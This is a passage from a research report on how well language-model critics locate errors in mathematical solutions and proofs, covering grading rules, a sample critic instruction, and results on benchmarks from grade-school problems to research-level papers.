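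### Deciding what counts as an error

Steps that inherit an error, such as step 5 of the square-root solution, matter only if the critic continues past the first error. Pandit and colleagues fail all such steps. This suits a competition, where one mistake rules out full marks, but the resulting list doesn't show a solver which steps need new reasoning and which need only the right input.

The judge's prompt needs an explicit rule for steps that are true but unjustified. Xiong and colleagues ask their judge whether a step contains "any explicit errors", which may lead it to overlook gaps. Kong and colleagues tell theirs to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it adequately, and to judge conservatively when the claim is plausible but thinly supported. The lenient wording suits short-answer problems, where a gap is often just skipped routine algebra, but proofs need the stricter wording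 because an unproved claim may be the entire hard part of the problem. Steps that are sound but make no progress can count as correct, as they do in Yang and colleagues' data.

The instructions can also call for a judgment of how serious an error is. Kong and colleagues define a fatal error as one that breaks the overall argument or stops it from establishing the conclusion, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence. A recoverable error is a local fault, such as a notation slip or a small missing justification, that a minor correction would fix without changing the strategy. By this definition, the error in step 4 of the square-root solution is recoverable, since testing both values removes the false one and leaves the answer at 9.

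VerifierBench's annotators examined the whole chain of reasoning because model-written proofs often contain small errors before the one that invalidates them. One proof in the set is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. Step 9 assumes that the only candidate the calculation produced must be the minimum, without proving that a minimum exists. A label for only the first error would mark step 5, although step 9 invalidates the proof. The annotators recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

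For scoring, however, Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has neither kind of error, so a critic that accepts a proof with one harmless sign error is scored as wrong.

### Which step is "first"

Even with agreed rules, one mistake can span two steps. Tang and colleagues describe a remainder problem in which the solver identifies the wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4, so either step could be called the error. In a probability problem, the human annotator marked step 2, but the overcounting that led to the error began in step 1. In a problem about pastries, the annotator marked step 4, but Tang and colleagues place the real error in step 5.

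Some evaluations accept an answer within one step of the human label. This avoids penalising a defensible choice, but it also makes guessing easier. In a five-step solution, a critic that always names step 3 would get credit for any error in steps 2, 3 or 4. The tolerance also depends on how the solution was divided into steps, since one step either way may cover a few lines in one solution and two long paragraphs in another.

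Tang and colleagues had seen critics name the right step for the wrong reason, so they also require the critic to supply a correction that leads to a valid solution. In a problem about handshakes, a critic correctly picked step 2 but misunderstood the mistake, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12.

### A sample instruction

The following instruction asks for a verdict on each step up to the first error:

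> You will receive a problem, a solution in numbered steps and sometimes a reference solution. Check the steps in order, testing each claim with your own calculation or argument instead of repeating the solver's. A step is wrong if it is false, does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps, or omits a justification that the conclusion needs. Do not fault a step for its style, for leaving out routine algebra or for being unnecessary. Accept valid methods that differ from the reference. Stop at the first wrong step, quote the faulty claim and give a reason a reader can check. Say whether a small correction would repair the argument. If you find no wrong step, report "no error".

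For the square-root solution, a good response would be:

Step 1 is correct because every solution of the original equation also satisfies the squared one. Step 2 is correct because moving all terms to one side gives x² − 11x + 18 = 0, and Step 3 is correct because expanding (x − 2)(x − 9) gives the same quadratic. The first error is in Step 4, which says "Both values satisfy the original equation." At x = 2, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. The repair is small and consists of testing both values and discarding x = 2. The final answer is still 9.

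The instruction deliberately has the critic stop at the first error, so the critic would miss a later fatal flaw like the one in the circle proof. For a long proof, the user can instead ask the critic to continue past recoverable errors and stop at the first fatal one. A short program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the step the critic named.

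## How well critics find errors in competition solutions

Researchers test critics on solutions whose errors people have already marked. Most are attempts at competition problems, whose official solutions help annotators recognise mistakes. The tests range from grade-school word problems to olympiad proofs, and critics that do well at one end of this range often fail at the other.

### Short solutions, mostly with a final answer

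Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from the test problems of four datasets. It has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, all written by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Half the solutions in each set reach the right answer, but many of these contain a wrong step, so 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions are flawed. Three experts marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more marked it until three agreed. The first three agreed on 96% of the correct GSM8K solutions but on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

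A critic's score is its balanced F1 for finding the first error, averaged over the four sets. The table shows some results from the test's release in late 2024.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 47.9% | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8% | 21.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
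| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 26.8% | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 76.2% | 52.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 79.2% | 53.5% | 61.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critic | 88.0% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 93.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that process reward models did worse than the best prompted critics, especially on hard problems, and suggested that critics benefit from reasoning before they judge. But model size also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9% as a prompted critic and 56.5% after Zheng and colleagues trained it as a process reward model on human step labels. The critics that beat it were mostly much larger or trained to reason at length, and the open critics also benefited from a majority vote over eight attempts.

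Small critics failed both by rejecting correct solutions and by missing errors. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 6% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted all of them but located 8% of the errors.

Process reward models have since improved. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from 2025, reached 78.3%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis of each step. It scored 75.8%. For each step, its input also includes the later steps and its own verdicts on earlier ones. In their analysis, showing a model the later steps cut the share of errors it placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped marking useful detours as mistakes.

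The top scores have barely changed since 2024, despite two years of rapid progress in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer commercial models in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all scored between 84.5% and 84.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8%. None reached o1-mini's 87.9%, but the prompts differed, so this does not mean that o1-mini is the better critic.

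*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (November 2026) used a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, to locate errors, and first tested it on a smaller sample of 200 solutions from GSM8K and MATH. The model accepted 97 of the 100 correct solutions and identified the labelled step in 85 of the 100 flawed ones, similar to o1-mini's averages of 96.5% and 86.2% on the same two sets. In 9 of the 15 misses, its answer was within one step of the label, and some of these answers may be as defensible as the label.

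### Inserted errors

PRMBench takes correct solutions from PRM800K and uses a language model to insert errors, which people then check. This lets the designers control the kinds of mistake in the test, but Pandit and colleagues point out that the inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally.

The standard PRMBench score covers every step. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 74.6% for their 14-billion-parameter model, 70.3% for an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 66.8% for GPT-4o. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead measured how often a critic found the first error in PRMBench's 6,216 altered solutions. The four commercial models scored between 47.1% and 48.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no training as a critic, scored 42.5%. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-4B was about 10 points behind the Claude models. The PRMBench gap of only about six points is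 small for models of such different ability, which suggests that something other than mathematical skill limits the score, perhaps disagreement over what counts as an error.

### Olympiad solutions by frontier models

Hard2Verify tests critics on work closer to what they would do today. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps, without tools. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a critic can rarely rely on remembering the result.

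The final set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, who had the official solutions, put every solution through one round of marking and three of review, which took over 500 hours in total. They marked 780 steps wrong, many because they depended on an earlier error. The published rates imply that only 42 solutions were correct throughout, including four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 attempts.

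The table shows how well some of the models identified the first error when Pandit and colleagues directly asked them to find it. An answer counts as a catch only if it names the right step.

| Model | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.2% | 32.3% | 45.4% |
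| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 26.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Some models that did well on ProcessBench scored much lower here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3% to 37.3%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0% to 2.5%. Llama accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but located the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

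Pandit and colleagues compare these scores with a 50% baseline for random guessing, which would put most of the models below chance. That baseline is too high for finding a step, though it suits a yes-or-no verdict. The solutions average about nine steps, so a critic that reported "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would locate about 5% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of around 10%. Against this 10% baseline, Qwen's process reward model is well above chance, and Llama is the only model in the table below it.

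Weak critics accept nearly every step, including the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues ranked the 23 prompted critics by how well they judged single steps. From the strongest critic to the weakest, the share of correct steps accepted rose slightly, but the share of wrong steps caught fell almost to zero. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% and caught 10%. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a minimum level of that ability.

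Approval from a critic like Llama is almost no evidence that a solution is correct. In this set, 21% of all solutions are correct, compared with 24% of those Llama approved. GPT-5 approved 46 solutions, of which 36 (78%) are correct.

A critic's score also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4 were the easiest to catch and errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro the hardest, even for Gemini itself. Gemini also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's.

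Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a critic that accepted every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the solver had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than accepting every step.

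A more recent test suggests that locating an error is still harder than detecting one. For *FaithSieve* (2026), experts marked the first wrong step in proofs that GPT-4o had written for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. GPT-5.4 read each proof once and correctly judged whether it was right or wrong in 88.3% of cases, but its full answer, including the location of any first wrong step, was correct in only 72.3%. In 56 proofs, it detected an error but picked the wrong step. These proofs came from a much weaker solver than those in Hard2Verify, so the scores are not directly comparable.

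### Grading whole proofs

IMO-GradingBench (Luong et al., 2025) contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to 30 IMO-level proof problems. It tests how well critics judge a whole solution, not how well they locate its errors. Most researchers who use it to test critics count a solution as correct only if it earned all seven points, as about 30% did.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on all 1,000 proofs. With a single check per proof, the model accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and had a balanced F1 of 76.8%, which implies that it caught about 66% of the flawed ones. The models they tested accepted correct proofs at nearly the same rate but varied widely in the share of flawed proofs they caught, much as in Hard2Verify.

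Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same prompt layout for every test, so their results show how one critic's performance changes with the material. In the table, the ProcessBench score is balanced F1 for finding the first error. The other two columns give the average of the acceptance and catch rates for the overall verdict. Guessing would score 50% on this average.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
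|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0% | 63.1% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.5% | 83.2% |

On ProcessBench, the four-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5.6 Sol and comes within two points of the Claude models. On IMO-GradingBench, it scores 28 points below Fable 5.1 and not far above guessing, because it accepts about 79% of all the proofs. Its training data resembles the ProcessBench solutions, which helps explain the difference. ProcessBench scores therefore deserve little weight in choosing a critic for proofs.

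The Hard2Verify column shows neither clear progress nor a decline since GPT-5, which averaged 89.7% on the same measure with the original prompt. With only 42 correct solutions, one changed verdict moves the acceptance rate by 2.4 points, and the sampling error of the average is roughly ±6 points. Most of the differences among the four commercial models are within that range.

### Partial credit

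A competition grader has to decide whether a solution contains an error and how many points to deduct for it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on this using Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each solution, they chose a target grade from 0 to 7, took a correct proof and inserted subtle errors that would lower its score to that grade under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded every solution.

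They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other gives j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the weight is the square of the difference, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

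The two experts' agreement score was 0.76. They gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Fourteen models graded the human-made set, and all scored below 0.70 for agreement with the human grades, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without either aid, the best model scored 0.53. The aids helped on average, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with them because these smaller models often failed to follow the reference proof.

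Three of the four models that the researchers examined most closely graded too generously. In single attempts with the full marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave an average of 1.35 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave an average of 0.69 points too few.

Ospanov and colleagues also built a grader, MABGrader, on the idea that judging a proposed grade is easier than choosing one from scratch. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of the proposed grades is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the program converts to between 0 and 1. After rating every grade once, the program sends the judge back to whichever grade g has the highest value of

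average rating of g + c √(2 ln t ÷ N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how many times the judge has already rated g, and c is a constant. The first term favours grades that have done well so far. The second favours grades with few ratings, so that one harsh rating does not eliminate the right answer. This is a standard method for the "multi-armed bandit" problem of dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options.

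With 16 rounds, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement with the human grades from 0.46 to 0.63. The lower figure is for a majority vote over 16 attempts with the best of three existing prompts. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.41 to 0.57 and Kimi K2.5 from 0.28 to 0.35. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66, the highest score of the four but still 0.10 below the experts. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade a proof of a new result. These figures are rough because the test used only 48 solutions to six problems.

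### Errors in the labels

Huang and colleagues checked whether a critic's disagreement with a human label should always count as the critic's error, as it has so far in this report. They ran several models on IMO-GradingBench, checking each proof as a whole and in parts and rejecting it if any check found an error. They then read a sample of the proofs that the annotators had given full marks but the model had rejected. They called the reported error critical if it affected the correctness of the whole proof, minor if easy to fix, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood.

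| Model | Cases read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of Gemini's ten apparent false flags pointed to real errors that the annotators had missed, but almost all of Qwen's were in fact false.

One of the proofs that GPT-5 rejected shows how an annotator could miss such an error. The problem asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy f(x − f(xy)) = f(x)f(1 − y). The proof lists five functions. It shows that if f is not constant and has a zero other than 0, its smallest positive zero must be 2 or 3. For the case of 2, the proof considers only functions whose zeros are exactly the even numbers, and derives a solution of that form. It never proves that the zeros must be the even numbers, so it doesn't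 rule out other solutions. The case of 3 has the same gap. A grader who compares the list of functions with the official answer and skims the cases could easily give the proof full marks.

Huang and colleagues judged the cases themselves, had an interest in their method's success, and read at most 20 cases per model. They checked only apparent false flags and did not look for sound proofs that the annotators had marked as flawed, so their review could only make the critics look better.

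Even so, a rough calculation suggests that such errors hide part of the lead that strong critics have over weak ones. On the full set, GPT-5-mini with the same method accepted 85.0% of the proofs labelled correct and caught 81.6% of the others, for a balanced F1 of 83.3%. It rejected about 45 of the roughly 300 proofs labelled correct. If half of those 45 really have a critical error, as in the sample, its true acceptance rate is about 92% and its balanced F1 about 87%. The same correction would leave Qwen3-30B's score almost unchanged.

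By the same estimate, even a perfect critic would reject at least 22 of the 300 proofs labelled correct, because those labels are wrong. Its measured acceptance rate would therefore be at most about 93%. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested on IMO-GradingBench score within five points of each other, so label errors on this scale could change their order. A critic that became more careful could even score lower.

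Huang and colleagues conclude that existing proof-checking benchmarks are no longer reliable for the strongest models. Their published count covers only IMO-GradingBench, so it does not give an error rate for Hard2Verify, whose labels went through three rounds of review. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some ProcessBench labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems, which is another possible reason scores on that benchmark have stalled.

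Labels produced by software can also be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also built a test of 200 proofs with labels derived from Lean, and all four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 inspect 60 steps that their process had classed as mathematical errors, without showing it the labels. It judged 26 of those steps sound. They attribute most of these cases to correct steps whose Lean translation had failed for technical reasons. But Opus 5 was also one of the critics under test, so its agreement with the other models is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. To compare strong critics fairly, someone has to read the disputed proofs, including those that the critic accepted and the annotators rejected.

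## How well critics find errors in university and research mathematics

Olympiad solutions draw on a fairly small stock of well-known methods, and graders have an official solution to compare them with. A research proof may run to dozens of pages and rely on specialist definitions and theorems from other papers. A new result has no reference solution. The critic has to check that each inference is valid, that the cited sources contain the claimed theorems, and that those theorems apply.

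In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians refereed AI-written solutions to ten unpublished research problems. They often found that solutions worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step. Some solutions justified a key claim by "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that did not contain it.

One problem concerned Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had already proved that a smooth band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide if the paper does not stretch. The new problem was to prove the same bound when the triangular pieces of the strip may stretch along some edges and shrink along others. One AI system simply cited Schwartz's theorem, which does not cover distorted pieces and is close to what the system had to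 prove. A critic that can recall the theorem but not its conditions could easily accept this step. In another problem, a system claimed that a lemma followed from published work. The lemma did not seem to appear in the cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample.

A critic may also be unable to find a cited theorem, which does not make the step wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that handles this by marking each step as verified, flawed or open. The agent can mark a step as verified only if every result used there has a proof or a precise source, along with a note on why the result applies. It can mark a step as flawed only if it can point to an explicit error. All other steps stay open.

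### VerifierBench: verdicts and reasons

VerifierBench, the July 2026 set of 888 model-written proofs, covers the level between olympiads and research. Its problems come from undergraduate and doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese contest for university students. Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it.

Kong and colleagues score each critic in two ways. The first score considers only whether the critic accepts or rejects the proof. For the second, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critique with the experts' analysis. A rejection of a flawed proof earns:

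- 1 point if the critique identifies every relevant error, for the right reasons and without significant false flags
- 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false flags
- 0.5 if the verdict is right but the critique misses the main error or matches the experts' analysis poorly

A critic that gives the wrong verdict scores 0. In the earlier proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter, a critic would get 0.5 for objecting only to the sign convention in step 5, and 0.75 for identifying the fatal gap in step 9 but missing the problem in step 5. When gpt-oss-120b graded with the experts' analysis, it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

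In the table, "verdict" refers to the first score and "reason" to the second.

| Model | Acceptance rate, verdict | Catch rate, verdict | Catch rate, reason | Balanced F1, verdict | Balanced F1, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1% | 65.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
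| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

Averaged across all eleven models, requiring a good reason lowered the catch rate by 12.3 points and balanced F1 by 9.0. Acceptance rates hardly changed, because a critic that accepts a correct proof has no error to explain.

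Out of every 100 flawed proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected about 73 but earned only about 55 points, a loss of 18. A correct rejection with a faulty critique loses at most half a point, so at least 36 of the 73 critiques had something missing or wrong. It is also possible that nearly all 73 had a smaller fault and lost a quarter of a point each. Correct rejections therefore often came with incomplete or inaccurate critiques, though the averages don't show how often the model misidentified the main error.

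Claude Opus 4.8 has a small gap for a different reason. It accepted 62% of the flawed proofs, but its critiques of those it rejected were usually sound, earning about 92% of the available credit, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. It might still suit a user who wants few but well-founded objections, but its approval is not reliable evidence that a proof is correct.

These scores probably understate performance on ordinary university proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and favoured those on which one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave conflicting verdicts across repeated checks. The labels may also be biased, because annotators could see model-written assessments of each proof. They were told not to trust these by default, but may still have missed some of the same errors as the models. Training can also help critics, since a smaller model that Kong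 and colleagues trained on expert annotations beat GPT-5.5-xhigh on 94 held-out proofs.

### Errors that authors later corrected

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArxivMathGradingBench, a test set of complete research papers. The team searched papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2023 and 2025 for revision notes in which mathematicians mentioned a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition in their own work. They then checked candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 known errors.

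The errors vary in importance. One author wrote that a colleague had pointed out a miscalculation in Lemma 4.1 and that the main results were unaffected. Another reported that the proof of Lemma 5 had ignored one of the conditions defining a surface. Because of that mistake, the author no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true.

The critic receives the paper as a PDF and returns a list of error locations. A language model then decides whether any of them match the location in the author's note. Barkallah and colleagues mainly tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from the first half of 2026, and combined the errors it reported over eight runs. Together, the runs missed about 40% of the known errors, or roughly 44 of the 109. The result was similar whether the model read the paper directly or first rewrote it as self-contained blocks, although rewriting it first found somewhat more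 errors.

The model also reported several errors per paper that matched no label. This lowers its measured precision, which is the share of reported errors that match a known one:

measured precision = reports that match a labelled error ÷ all reports

Some reports that match no labelled error may still be correct, because an author may not know about a second mistake or may fix it without mentioning it in the revision note. Suppose a critic reports six errors in a paper with one labelled error, and one report matches. Its measured precision is 1/6, or 17%. If two of the other reports are also right, its true precision is 3/6, or 50%. Counting unlabelled errors can only raise precision, so the measured figure is a lower bound.

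That bound concerns only the location of errors, so a critic that flags the right place for the wrong reason still gets credit. This inflates both its precision and its catch rate. Because all the papers contain errors, the benchmark also cannot measure how often a critic would raise no objections to a correct paper.

### Referee reports on AI-written proofs

The First Proof project offers more detailed labels. It began when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (February 2026) and briefly kept the answers encrypted. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online before, so a model could not look up a solution.

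The second batch, in June 2026, was a formal benchmark. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems and obtained 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had produced which. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

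Barkallah and colleagues turned these reports into FirstProofGradingBench. They dropped one system whose proofs each had many errors, then kept only the solutions that all the referees considered flawless or all considered in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' comments into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and an explanation. One error is an incorrect definition of a specialist object in von Neumann algebra theory. Another is a claim, made without any calculation or argument, that certain geometric relations reverse under a symmetry.

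A critic must identify and explain the error, not just locate it. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, searched the web for definitions, checked cited results and looked for counterexamples. In a single run, it found about 13 of the 24 errors (54%), and 76% of the errors it reported matched the referees' list. More runs hardly increased the share it found, which suggests that it missed the same errors each time. Checking the proof in self-contained blocks raised the share found in a single run to 66%, or about three more of the errors.

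These percentages are rough because there are so few errors. Even if the 24 errors were independent, a 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 24 would run from about 35% to 72%. The true uncertainty is larger because several errors can come from one proof and several proofs can address one problem. With only three correct proofs, one false alarm changes the acceptance rate by 33 percentage points. The selection also excluded solutions on which the referees disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest to judge.

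In this test, GPT-5.5 compiled the list of errors, acted as the critic and decided which reports matched. Three of the four First Proof systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the critic was largely checking output from a closely related model. Here too, some unmatched reports may be correct, because a referee who has found a decisive flaw has little reason to list every other mistake. Barkallah and colleagues nevertheless treat the referees' list as complete and the 76% as a direct measurement of precision.

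Comparing the same critics on competition and research problems gives further evidence that research proofs are hard to check. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had two models from 2025 vote 16 times on each solution. For each test set, they chose a voting threshold that rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions caught at that threshold.

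| Critic | Hard2Verify | Putnam100 | First Proof solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 58.1% | 42.6% |

Both models did worst on the research proofs. But gpt-oss-120b found the Putnam solutions almost as difficult, so the level of the mathematics does not fully explain its performance. Nie and colleagues set the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

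### Critics and provers in late 2026

Models have become much better at proving theorems since the second batch. First Proof (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new research problems on its own. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system, solved nine. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models it uses. Each problem had a correct solution from at least one system, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

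This batch also deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no sound proof. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five solutions and submitted five. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the submitted solutions were correct and two were flawed.

AI systems have also settled major open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which L. Alpöge found with Claude and released as about 17 million lines of Lean. Many other results appear only in ordinary prose. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

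The original tests on VerifierBench, ArxivMathGradingBench and FirstProofGradingBench used no model newer than the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 generation. For later models, the evidence comes mainly from case studies. *KAPPA*, a system that checks statistics papers with Lean and language model agents, found the published errors in three papers whose authors later corrected them. *KAPPA* (2026) also reports that the same model working as a single agent found those errors, but missed problems in the longest paper and assumed some results without stating the assumptions. The case studies cover only seven papers, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

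Nie and colleagues tested their own system, OSVerify, in which one model flags possible errors and another checks whether each is real and serious. With GPT-6 Astra as the critic, it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions survived after revision. So a current critic can find real errors in frontier research that the model behind the papers missed. But nobody knows how many errors the preprints contain, so the test can't measure what fraction of them the system finds.

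In another case, human reviewers missed a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also missed it. OSVerify found it using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, presents this as evidence that a critic's search method matters as well as its underlying model. A single error chosen by the system's developers cannot show how much the search method helps, but it shows that a dozen reviews by leading models can miss a mistake in a research proof.

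## Checking long reasoning traces and arguments outside mathematics

A written solution presents an argument that the solver has already settled on. A reasoning model also produces a trace, the raw working it writes before its answer, in which it may try an approach, make a mistake, notice it and start again. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this backtracking as abandoning or correcting an earlier idea, calculation or approach and adopting a new one.

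Backtracking undermines the usual reason for looking for the first erroneous step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that one false step invalidates a chain of reasoning only if no later step can correct it. A critic that stops at the first false statement in a trace may report an error that the solver later fixed and miss a subsequent one that was left uncorrected.

### Errors that the solver never corrects

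*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead has the critic look for the first critical error, defined as a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and from which the solver does not recover. The critic therefore has to read on and check whether a later step corrects or disputes the claim.

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest real solution of √(x + 7) = x − 5, and a model's trace reads:

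1. Squaring both sides gives x² − 11x + 18 = 0.
2. This factors as (x − 3)(x − 6) = 0, so x = 3 or x = 6.
3. Wait, 3 + 6 is 9, not 11. The factors are (x − 2)(x − 9), so x = 2 or x = 9.
4. Both values satisfy the original equation.
5. The smaller value is 2, so the answer is 2.

The first false statement is in step 2, but step 3 withdraws it and nothing later depends on it. The first critical error is in step 4, because only 9 satisfies the original equation and the solver never checks. Yang and colleagues apply the definition of a critical error only to failed attempts, so it does not settle whether step 4 would still be critical if the problem had asked for the largest solution and the solver had answered correctly.

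*The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests that the same result could also be reached by deleting whatever the solver has retracted and judging the argument that remains. Without step 2, the trace above is an ordinary solution whose first error is in step 4. The paper does not test this idea.

A user can tell the critic to report a false step only if no later step withdraws it and the conclusion still depends on it. The word "wait" is not proof of a repair, since many rechecks achieve nothing. The critic may also have to process many steps before reaching the first error. When Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed traces, more than 60% of the errors came after the fiftieth step.

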